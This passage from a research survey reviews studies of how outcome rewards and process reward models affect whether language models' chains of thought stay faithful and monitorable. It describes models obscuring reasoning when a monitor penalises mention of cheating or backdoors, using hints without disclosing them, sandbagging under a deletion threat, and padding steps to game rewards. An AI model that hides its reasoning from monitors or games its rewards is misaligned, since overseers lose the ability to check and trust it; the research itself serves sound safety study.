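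Both calculations leave out the model's internal computation. In a real network, the parameters that carry out this computation also produce the chain and the answer, so rewarding either the chain or the answer can change the other. Researchers have tested this effect, called spillover, directly.

Some evidence suggests that starting habits persist. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* followed a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 separate tasks and measured how much its answers changed when its reasoning was cut short. This measure of causal importance fell on 19 tasks. Tasks where it was high at the start also tended to have high values at the end, with a rank correlation of 0.40. The correlation was 0.62 for a measure of whether a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. These correlations across tasks are moderate, so much of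 the variation could have other causes.

One of those causes is whether the task needs written steps. The same study trained a second copy of the model on each task to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with low scores on both measures, the second copy was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was ahead by about 18 points. When the written steps contribute nothing to accuracy, *q*(*c*) is nearly the same for every chain, so outcome training does little to keep the steps informative.

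Penalizing or limiting length can also break the tie. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.001 of reward per token, λ is 0.05, and mentioning the leak takes 50 tokens. The mention lowers the reward by 0.05, which multiplies its odds by *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. In the example above, the admission rate among right answers would fall from 25% to 11%. With this penalty, the reward is no longer purely outcome-based, since it depends on the length of the chain, but this is easy to overlook because the penalty doesn't depend on the chain's content. A hard limit has a similar effect if attempts that run out of tokens earn no reward.

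### When a reward on the reasoning conflicts with the task

In March 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for predicting how such mixed rewards affect monitorability. They split the total reward into an output part, which depends only on the result, and a reasoning part, which depends only on the text of the chain of thought. They ask whether a chain can score well on the reasoning part and still describe the computation that earns the output part.

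| Relation between the two parts | Definition | Example | Predicted monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing a chain that scores well makes the model do computations that also improve the result | A grader rewards valid steps in a derivation | Rises |
| Orthogonal | Some chain scores well and also describes the computation accurately | A bonus for writing in capital letters | Unchanged |
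| In conflict | No chain that scores well can describe the computation | The model can pass the tests only by cheating, and a monitor penalises any mention of cheating | Falls |

A pure outcome reward has no part that scores the reasoning, so any accurate chain satisfies the definition of orthogonal and the framework predicts no loss of transparency. This prediction assumes that chains are transparent when training starts and that the computation of interest takes place in the text. The second assumption fails on tasks that a model can solve without written reasoning, so the 19 declines in causal importance fall outside the cases the framework covers and don't refute it.

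Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions with several pairs of rewards in two settings. In the first, a model had to track a coin through a series of flips and report its final state, while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. One of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty. It conflicted with the task because it left the model too little room to track the coin in plain words, even though it didn't forbid any topic. The model switched to abbreviations, and a reader could no longer tell with confidence what it was reasoning about.

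The second setting was a programming task involving backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let someone bypass a program's protections. The monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. The researchers used both ordinary and in-context reinforcement learning. In the in-context version, a model adapts to rewards shown in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. In both settings, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards but stayed high under orthogonal and aligned rewards.

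The conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong tendency to reason transparently, and suggest that it explains why some earlier experiments showed no obfuscation even though the rewards encouraged it. If so, a reward that leaves monitorability intact in a short training run could destroy it in a longer one.

The experiments couldn't show whether aligned rewards raise monitorability, which matters for process supervision, because monitorability began at its ceiling. They support only the weaker claim that aligned rewards don't harm it.

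Developers also often can't tell in advance which category a pair of rewards belongs to, because that depends on which computation ends up earning the outcome reward. Suppose a process reward model gives high scores to valid derivations and low scores to lines such as "the prompt says the answer is 12". On an ordinary problem, it is aligned with the outcome reward. If the answer has leaked and the model can only get the problem right by copying it, the two rewards are in conflict, because the process reward model scores a valid-looking derivation above an honest report of the copying. A developer who doesn't know about the leak would wrongly classify the pair as aligned.

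### Learning to reason from the answer alone

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that, in one setting, an outcome reward can produce good reasoning in a model that starts with only a slight tendency toward it.

Their task uses a graph made of two separate chains of *n* points, with an arrow from each point to the next. The model sees all the arrows in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, and has to name the last point on the same chain. It can write down other points first. The reward is 1 if the model names the correct end point and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it wrote before that.

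They first show that the model needs the intermediate text. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) of any fixed depth cannot reliably solve some versions of the task in a single step. With intermediate steps, even one layer is enough. But the model can earn the same, nearly full reward in many ways. It can follow the arrows directly to the end, or move back and forth along the correct chain for any number of steps before arriving.

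Which of these the model learns depends on the training examples. If a fixed share *m* of them start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the arrows. The probability of a wrong step falls below any chosen ε within a training time of order *n*²/(*m*ε²), and the model then handles starting points at any distance, including ones absent from training. Halving the permitted error quadruples this bound on training time. The result is unusually explicit about the amount of training, but it is an upper bound on the time needed for improvement.

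If every training example starts at least some fixed fraction of *n* away from the end, the model's behaviour stays close to where it began for a time that grows exponentially with *n*. As a rough example, suppose that each step follows the arrow with probability 0.8, and that any other step leaves the model equally likely to finish at either end. From two steps away, it succeeds 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 82% of the time. From twenty steps away, it succeeds 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A small improvement in each step therefore has a visible effect on the reward from two steps away, but almost none from twenty.

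The proof needs strong assumptions. The network has one layer and a simplified form of attention, only part of it learns, and it starts with a weak preference for moving forwards along the arrows. Training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that, in simulations, the result holds without most of these assumptions. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations, with a reward for the right answer in the right format. After training only on level 15, the hardest, the model solved 52.9% of test problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture that stopped at level 10.

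A language model annotated 100 correct solutions to a version of the equations with a single chain of dependencies. It classified 98 as tracing the dependencies back from the target and then calculating forwards. This is evidence that the written reasoning was orderly, but it doesn't directly test whether the answers depended on that reasoning.

In the graph task, the text is almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the model computes each point from the previous one and cannot reliably reach the end any other way. The theorem therefore supports the idea that outcome rewards are safest where the model needs the written steps. It doesn't cover leaked answers or models that gradually become able to skip steps. The importance of easy examples is another complication, because easy problems are the ones a capable language model can most often solve without writing anything down.

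### Over-optimisation curves

The closest thing to an established law relating the amount of reward training to its effects comes from earlier work on human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. The reward model is an imperfect proxy, so training past a certain point leads to over-optimisation, where the scores keep rising but the quality people care about falls.

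Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They called its scores the gold reward and used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves were

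*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, among other things. The first curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold reward peaks at *d* ≈ 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20) and returns to its starting value at *d* ≈ 12.2 (a divergence of about 148). Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the decline was gentler.

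*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

There are two reasons not to reuse the formula with faithfulness on the vertical axis. First, the gold reward rises initially because the proxy was trained to predict it. Outcome rewards aren't trained to predict faithfulness, so faithfulness might initially rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the difference between *u* and *v*. Second, Gao and colleagues attribute the later decline in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. This explanation doesn't apply to a program that compares a number with the correct answer, because the program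 has no training data. Automatic checks can still have loopholes, such as weak software tests that a model can pass by cheating, but these don't depend on the size of a reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, make the role of the learned proxy explicit. They prove that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

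where *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy, *p* is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of the true rewards. Beyond a certain *K*, only more comparisons can raise this ceiling, and they raise it slowly. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward of their smallest proxies followed √log *M* closely (*R*² = 0.992), though log *M* fitted almost as well (0.990). With an exact answer checker there is no *M*, so this part of the law has nothing to refer to.

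The formula is also a poor fit at very small and very large *d*. Its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails near there, so it may be unreliable for small amounts of training. A linear estimate, in which halving the pressure halves the damage, is simpler but would need separate evidence. At large *d*, the curve falls without limit, but an admission rate can't go below zero.

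Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for a similar gain, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had roughly the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Their procedure applies to faithfulness better than their formula does. They chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then checked its predictions up to *n* = 60,000. Researchers could similarly fit a curve to faithfulness at the early checkpoints of a training run and check its predictions at the later ones.

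## Training runs followed checkpoint by checkpoint

Whether outcome rewards make faithful reasoning more or less common depends on the training problems, so theory alone can't settle the question. Researchers can test it by saving checkpoints during ordinary outcome training and evaluating them. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), were among those who noticed that models become easier to monitor early in training, then stop improving or slip back. Xiong and colleagues started from this pattern in their 2026 study of monitorability. They call the early rise a "free gift" because the reward doesn't target monitorability.

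### An early rise, then a plateau

Xiong and colleagues used two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Both had learned to write long chains of thought from worked examples before outcome training began, which is the usual order. They trained separate copies on mathematics, code, science and instruction following (requests with constraints that a program can check), and on mixtures of these.

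They then gave the checkpoints questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints quoted a Stanford professor. Others showed what looked like the grader's code, or included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. A larger model served as the monitor. The table shows changes in g-mean², which rises with correct detections and falls with false alarms, averaged over both models and test questions in science, code and general knowledge. The last column is calculated from the sizes of the data sets.

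| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change, steps 300–800 | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 | 5.5 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 | 7.5 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 | 20 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 | 20 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 | 20 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 | 28 |

Training on mathematics made the reasoning easier to monitor on other subjects, but about a third of that gain later disappeared. When training used the full mixture, the monitorability score kept rising.

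The early figures probably overstate the rise somewhat. Xiong and colleagues took the best checkpoint within the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If six checkpoints had the same true score and each measurement had a standard error of 0.03, the best measurement would be about 0.04 too high on average. This also makes the later change look worse, because it is measured from an inflated peak. An error of that size would account for much of the gain from science training and for the whole later loss in mathematics, but not for gains of 0.15 or more.

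The averages also hide some declines. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science lowered the score slightly on science questions and substantially on both code and a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The prompt in that test includes a warning that the developers will delete the model if it shows dangerous knowledge, and the monitor checks whether the model's chain of thought includes this threat as a reason for a wrong answer.

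Xiong and colleagues credit the variety of the full mixture for its continued improvement, but repetition may matter too. Every run used the same number of attempts, so runs on smaller data sets repeated their problems more often. The mathematics run went through its 5,000 problems about 20 times, while the full-mixture run went through its 18,600 only five or six times. The two mixed runs repeated their problems least and improved most after step 300. A run on 18,600 distinct mathematics problems would help separate the two explanations.

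### What the training problems taught

Instruction following gave the largest early gain of any data set, and it also helped when added late. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other three subjects, then for 600 more on instruction following alone. The peak score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 in the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the smaller one. These models trained for 1,200 steps in total, compared with 800 for the others, but the extra steps alone probably don't explain the increase, because the late gains on the three-subject mixture were small.

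Among checkpoints trained without instruction-following data, the ability to follow instructions had a weak or even negative correlation with monitorability, so this ability does not seem to be what makes a model monitorable. The smaller model became markedly worse at other tasks when it trained only on instruction-following data.

General capability did not reliably predict monitorability. The correlation between them was positive for some subjects and negative for others, and the pattern differed between the two models that Xiong and colleagues trained. Julian H, RohanS and colleagues write in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, from the SPAR research programme, that monitoring may become a core pillar of AI safety if further capability advances do not significantly degrade it. Xiong and colleagues' results give no general reason to expect capability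 gains to either degrade or preserve monitorability.

The main runs limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics with higher limits, accuracy rose slightly but the average g-mean² fell, from 0.36 to 0.34 at 6,144 tokens and 0.29 at 8,192. The drop was largest on code, from 0.47 to 0.30, and there was almost no drop on general knowledge. They suggest that longer attempts encourage diffuse, redundant reasoning that is harder to monitor.

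This result is consistent with the theoretical argument that a tight limit discourages a model from mentioning a hint, since the mention uses tokens. That argument applies to training problems that contain hints. These were ordinary mathematics problems, so training under a tight limit gave the model no practice at leaving hints out.

Difficulty had a larger effect than length. This smaller model scored 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.21 after hard ones, and 0.36 after a medium set that mixed the two. The gap was wider on mathematics questions, with 0.45 after easy training and 0.06 after hard training. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model succeeded too rarely on hard problems for the reward to shape its output. But the hard problems were those with 1 to 8 correct attempts out of 16, so this explanation would require a lower success rate in training than the difficulty ratings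 imply.

### Whether faithfulness itself rose

As outcome training proceeds, a model's outputs usually become less varied. Xiong and colleagues measured this with entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Checkpoints with lower entropy tended to have higher monitorability, and on medical questions the correlation between the two was −0.82 in the smaller model.

The early rise could occur because the model's outputs become less varied, without the model learning anything about disclosure. When two habits earn the same reward, training tends to favour the one that was already more common, so a model that usually mentioned hints at the start could come to mention them almost always. The rise would then depend on habits the model acquired before outcome training.

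The second part of their explanation concerns attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. Higher-scoring checkpoints gave more weight to the prompt when processing both the reasoning and the answer. They also tended to give less weight to the reasoning when processing the answer.

A model that attends closely to the prompt is more likely to mention the hints, because they are in the prompt. But if its answer also draws more directly on the prompt, the chain of thought may be a plausible account written alongside the decision rather than part of how the model reached it. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

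Neither mechanism is firmly established. Many quantities drift steadily during a training run, and any two of them will correlate across its checkpoints even if neither causes the other. Attention weights also don't measure how much an answer depends on the text the model attends to.

Swapping the conclusion of the reasoning is a more direct check. In the larger model, checkpoints that did well on the hint tests mostly did well on this test too, which suggests that their answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. In the smaller model, the two kinds of test agreed on mathematics but not consistently elsewhere.

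### The reported loss of 10 to 14 points

Other studies find that outcome training reduces faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) states that standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowers it by 10 to 14 points while accuracy holds up. That figure comes from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), where it applies only to published versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B. *RFEval* scores faithfulness as the percentage of test cases that meet its definition.

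| Published version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Imitation only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Outcome training only | 58.7 | – |
| Imitation, then outcome training | 46.3 | 50.9 |

The drop from the second row to the last is 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. Outcome training applied directly to the MiMo base model made almost no difference. The loss appeared only where outcome training followed imitation, so the result is especially relevant to reasoning a model first learned from good examples. But these are finished models rather than checkpoints from one run, and the developers may have changed more than the reward between versions.

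To calculate the score, Han and colleagues first let a model solve a problem normally. They then start it again with a flawed argument already written at the beginning of its chain of thought, and let it continue. For the face-mask problem, the planted argument might add 3 and 2 to get 5 masks a day, and conclude that the answer is 10. The model passes if its reasoning is consistent with its answer both times and the planted argument changes either its later reasoning or its answer.

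A model passes if it continues from the planted argument and answers 10. It fails if it switches to 12 without explanation, because its text is inconsistent. By the published definition, it also fails if it points out the mistake and returns to 12, because the planted argument has not changed its answer. Across the twelve models in the main comparison, most failures involved inconsistency after the planted argument.

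As with swapped conclusions, some of the lost points may reflect a better ability to recover from errors, since outcome training always rewards answering 12. Unexplained recovery is still a problem for a monitor, because the text supports one answer and the model gives another. But the test uses planted errors, so it doesn't show how often trained models correct their own mistakes without saying so in ordinary use.

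Han and colleagues think the difference arises because imitation training rewards a whole coherent text, while outcome training mainly rewards the final answer and the format.

### More useful text, less dependence on it

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to describe an image's quality and then rate it. The reward depended on how well the rating agreed with human ratings. The researchers compared the models before and after training but did not test intermediate checkpoints.

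In one test, researchers replaced a model's chain of thought with the one it had written for a different image. Before training, this swap cut the rank correlation between the 7-billion-parameter model's ratings and human ratings from 0.60 to 0.05 (1 means the two orders match perfectly). After training, the swap lowered the correlation only from 0.89 to 0.81, so the model was mostly rating the image in front of it whatever the text said. The larger model remained more dependent on the text. After training, the swap lowered its correlation from 0.82 to 0.39.

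Neutral filler of the same length had little effect on any of these models, even before training. They evidently didn't need the description to produce a rating, but would follow a wrong one. Outcome training largely stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from following wrong descriptions, which made it more accurate and less dependent on the reasoning.

Meanwhile, the descriptions became more informative. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model the descriptions written by its trained counterpart, the correlation between its ratings and human ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained model did almost as well with the untrained model's descriptions as with its own. A reader could therefore learn more about the images from the new descriptions, but would find them a less reliable guide to how the trained model arrived at its ratings.

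### Demonstrations before outcome training

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* comes closest to directly testing how earlier demonstrations affect later outcome training. It measures causal importance by cutting the reasoning short, and sufficiency by checking whether a second model can recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

With outcome rewards alone, causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On a task that required applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to vague plans that skipped the intermediate grids. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, one model's entire chain of thought after training was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

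The researchers then took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. They asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write demonstrations that explained its steps as if to a student. Before outcome training, they showed the model they were training between 2 and 512 of these demonstrations, and it learned to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers.

| Demonstrations | Causal importance after outcome training | Sufficiency after outcome training |
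|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Both measures rose during outcome training if the model had first been trained on demonstrations, and fell otherwise. Accuracy ended at about 0.3 without demonstrations and between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger demonstration sets. A plausible explanation is that the demonstrations taught the model a procedure that needed written steps, and the reward then favoured carrying out that procedure well because accuracy depended on it.

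So on these tasks, reasoning that the model had learned from good examples improved during outcome training. The training was fairly short, however, so a later decline remains possible. Each task had 20,000 examples with 8 attempts at each, or about 160,000 attempts if the model saw each example once, which is a tenth of the number in the 800-step runs by Xiong and colleagues.

Chess experiments also suggest that the type of demonstration matters. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a model that first learned to name the best move directly played most strongly after reinforcement learning, but its reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. A model that first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, trained more stably and kept its reasoning consistent with its moves.

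A model's reasoning can improve without becoming more faithful. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) followed chess models with 20 and 50 million parameters for up to 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Their chains of thought were explicit sequences of moves, which made them easy to check. These sequences improved with training, though the models still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves. On harder puzzles, training brought out correct moves that had previously been absent but also reinforced wrong ones. These results don't show whether the models chose their moves because of the sequences they had written.

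Conversely, reasoning can be faithful but invalid. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that, on the hardest level of a collection of competition mathematics problems, outcome training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The paper illustrates the clearer reasoning with a problem about the area enclosed by two V-shaped lines. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes it as a triangle with the wrong corners, whose area also happens to be 4.5. Its answer may well have depended on the written calculation, which would make the reasoning faithful in that respect, but the derivation is invalid.

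### Why the results disagree

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes the earlier evidence on reinforcement learning and monitorability as inconsistent, and much of the inconsistency comes from the use of different measures. Basu and Chakraborty delete one sentence of reasoning at a time and count how often the answer changes. On grade-school mathematics, the answer changed for 91% and 93% of the steps written by two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Han and colleagues tested models with the same names on a set that included some grade-school mathematics, and the models passed the planted-error test only 33% and 31% of the time. The first pair of percentages counts steps and the second counts problems, but the two results still give very different impressions of the models.

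Basu and Chakraborty conclude from their scores that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes steps matter. Their evidence is weak, since they compare models from different developers and classify Grok-4 as not trained this way partly because of how it behaved.

A single change in a model could also raise one measure and lower another. If outcome training makes a model rely more on its input, the model may detect and mention hints in the prompt more often, which would raise its g-mean². It would also rely less on an altered chain of thought, which would lower its score on a swapping test. The attention results from Xiong and colleagues and the image results from Li and colleagues are both consistent with this, but nobody has run the two tests on the same checkpoints of an image-scoring model.

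Under nearly identical training, causal importance rose on hard mathematics but fell on 19 of the 40 other tasks. Because the measure was the same throughout, differences in measure can't fully explain the results. The training problems and the model's starting habits must also matter.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the training data. They added a hint to each prompt, an unverified preliminary rating of either 4.5 or 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Two training runs used the same starting model, images and reward. In one, the high rating accompanied the better images about 90% of the time, and in the other the ratings were random. Before training, switching the hint from low to high raised the model's own rating of the same image by 0.82 points on average. This effect grew to 1.37 points after training with informative hints and fell to less than 0.01 after training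 with random ones. The experiment measured the hint's influence rather than whether the model disclosed it, but any count of undisclosed influence would depend heavily on such a difference in susceptibility.

The role of model size is less clear. In the 40-task study, most tasks ended with low scores in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while sufficiency generally improved in a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger image-scoring model also kept more of its dependence on the text. However, rises and falls both occur among models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the disagreement.

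The length of training also cannot explain the difference. Without demonstrations, causal importance on the eight difficult tasks fell quickly, in runs of roughly 160,000 attempts, whereas g-mean² made its early rise over as many as 600,000. If faithfulness declined with the amount of outcome training, it should have fallen more in the longer runs. Xiong and colleagues report an average gain turning into a loss as training continued only in the mathematics run, and that loss of 0.04 is small enough that choosing the best early checkpoint for comparison could account for it.

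## Experiments that combine process rewards with outcome rewards

The training runs described so far rewarded little besides the result. To preserve the reasoning habits a model learned from good examples, a developer could also continue to reward its reasoning steps. This usually requires a process reward model, because a training run produces far more steps than people can grade.

### How a process reward model learns to score steps

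To build a process reward model, developers collect written solutions, divide them into steps, label each step, and train a language model to predict the labels. People can provide the labels, as they did for Lightman and colleagues, but expert annotation is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a second language model, the completer. To label a step, the completer finishes the solution from that step several times (eight in their experiments), and a program counts the endings with the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any ending is correct and 0 otherwise, while the soft label is the share of correct endings.

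Suppose the masks in the face-mask problem come in packs of four, and the question is how many packs Tyrion needs for two days. The solution below reaches the right answer, 3, but its second step is nonsense. The counts are invented.

| Step | Correct endings out of 8 | Hard label | Soft label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | correct |
| 2. "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | incorrect |
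| 3. 12 ÷ 4 = 3 packs | 8 | 1 | 1 | none |

The completer gives step 2 a high label because 12 is the right number to continue from. Step 3 has no human label because Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake.

Completing every step many times, as *Math-Shepherd* does, is slow. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a faster method that uses binary search to find the first error. If the first half of a solution can still lead to the right answer, the method treats that half as correct and searches the second half, halving the search each time. For a 16-step solution with 8 completions per check, this takes about 32 completions instead of 128.

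### Turning step scores into one reward

Developers have to combine the step scores to compare whole solutions. Suppose a reward model trained on human labels gives the three steps shown above scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, and a second model, trained on completions, reproduces the soft labels. The last column shows a sound two-step solution, and the first model gives each of its steps 0.95.

| | Flawed solution, human labels | Flawed solution, completion labels | Sound solution, human labels |
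|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 1.95 | 2.63 | 1.90 |

The product of the step scores estimates the chance that every step is correct, if the scores are independent probabilities. It slightly penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each come to only 0.60. The minimum avoids this but ignores every mistake except the worst. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two when choosing among solutions, with 78.2% of their test problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

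The sum ranks the flawed solution above the sound one because the flawed solution has an extra step. This matters in reinforcement learning because a model rewarded after every step learns to increase the total. Wang and colleagues used the minimum step score to rank solutions but gave a reward after each step in training. A reward model that ranks solutions well can therefore still encourage padding when a developer trains a model on its scores.

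### An outcome reward in instalments

Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Let *V_i* be the probability that the completer reaches the correct answer when continuing from the first *i* steps. The soft label estimates *V_i*, so it comes from outcomes even though it is attached to a step.

The connection is exact in one version of the method. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes reward models that score a step by its progress, the change it makes to the chance of success. Over a solution with *n* steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

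(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + … + (*V_n* − *V*_{*n*−1}) = *V_n* − *V*₀.

*V_n* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *V*₀ is the same for every attempt at a problem. The step rewards therefore add up to the outcome reward minus a constant. If the completer solves the mask problem from scratch 5 times out of 8, *V*₀ is 0.625. Each of the three steps, including the nonsensical one, then gets a reward of 0.125, for a total of 0.375, which is 1 − 0.625. Splitting the reward across steps can speed up learning by showing which steps helped, but complete attempts still rank exactly as they do under the outcome reward.

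Labels like these favour steps that are likely to lead to a correct answer, whether or not those steps are faithful. If the prompt leaks the answer and the completer sees the same prompt, nearly every completion will end correctly, so a step would get a high label whether it admitted the leak, gave invented working or was gibberish.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes completion-based labels as "anchored to the final target". The survey also covers PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels without a separate step-labelling stage and keeps updating the reward model on attempts by the model being trained. A training recipe can therefore include "process rewards" even if no one has judged a single step.

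Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this effect at Alibaba by training similar reward models on three kinds of label and testing them on two tasks. The first task was to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by final answers, and the second was to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The error-finding score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

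| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error finding, average | Error finding, grade school | Error finding, olympiad-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Of the three kinds of labels, completion labels were the best for picking answers and the worst for finding errors. The three differed by only about a point in picking answers, though, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) beat them all. Completion labels did well at both tasks on grade-school problems but failed on harder ones, where a completer often can't reach the right answer from a sound partial solution and sometimes reaches it from an unsound one.

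Zhang and colleagues found a further sign that process reward models drift towards judging outcomes. In many existing models, the lowest score in a solution very often fell on the final step, where the answer appears. If a developer ranks solutions by their minimum score, such a model mostly checks the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also filtered their training data, keeping only the solutions on which the completer and a language-model judge agreed about where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

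### Two early comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained two reward models for grade-school mathematics. One learned from human step labels on 1,560 solutions. The other also scored each step, but learned only from whether the final answer was right. To their surprise, the second model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own outcome labels only 77%. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, but warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

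They then used each reward model for reinforcement learning, starting from the model trained to imitate human solutions. The table shows the share of right answers whose reasoning contained a mistaken step, and the share of answers that were wrong. In every row, a reward model also picked the final solution from 96 attempts.

| Training after imitation | Right answers with a mistaken step | Wrong answers |
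|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Final-answer check | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Reward model with outcome labels | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Reward model with human step labels | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The last row used the step-labelled model to pick solutions, and the others used the outcome-labelled one. The step errors are too close to rank. Imitation with a majority vote gave 11.4%, and most of the improvement over that came from selecting solutions. Selection doesn't change the model's parameters, so someone who reads a single attempt from the trained model doesn't get this benefit.

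The two reward models were trained on different labels, but both took the reasoning as input. An outcome-labelled reward model can therefore directly reward or penalise the reasoning, which a final-answer check can't do. In models that started without imitation, training on the reward model's scores instead of the answer check reduced mistaken steps from 12.4% to 5.5%.

Lightman and colleagues used harder, competition-style problems and collected far more step labels. Given 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems, their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcome labels and 69.6% for majority voting. Because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, the team also ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. Process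 labels gave better results at every data set size.

On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-labelled model's choices got slightly worse as the number of attempts grew, because more attempts gave it more chances to pick a convincing wrong solution. The process reward model's choices did not get worse. This is a small dose-response result, but what increased was the number of attempts sampled from a fixed model, not the amount of training.

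Although the human labels are numerous, they also include relatively few cases like the nonsensical step above, where a right answer follows a bad step. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed annotators persuasive solutions with wrong answers, because those were the most useful for training the reward model. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer.

### Varying the mix

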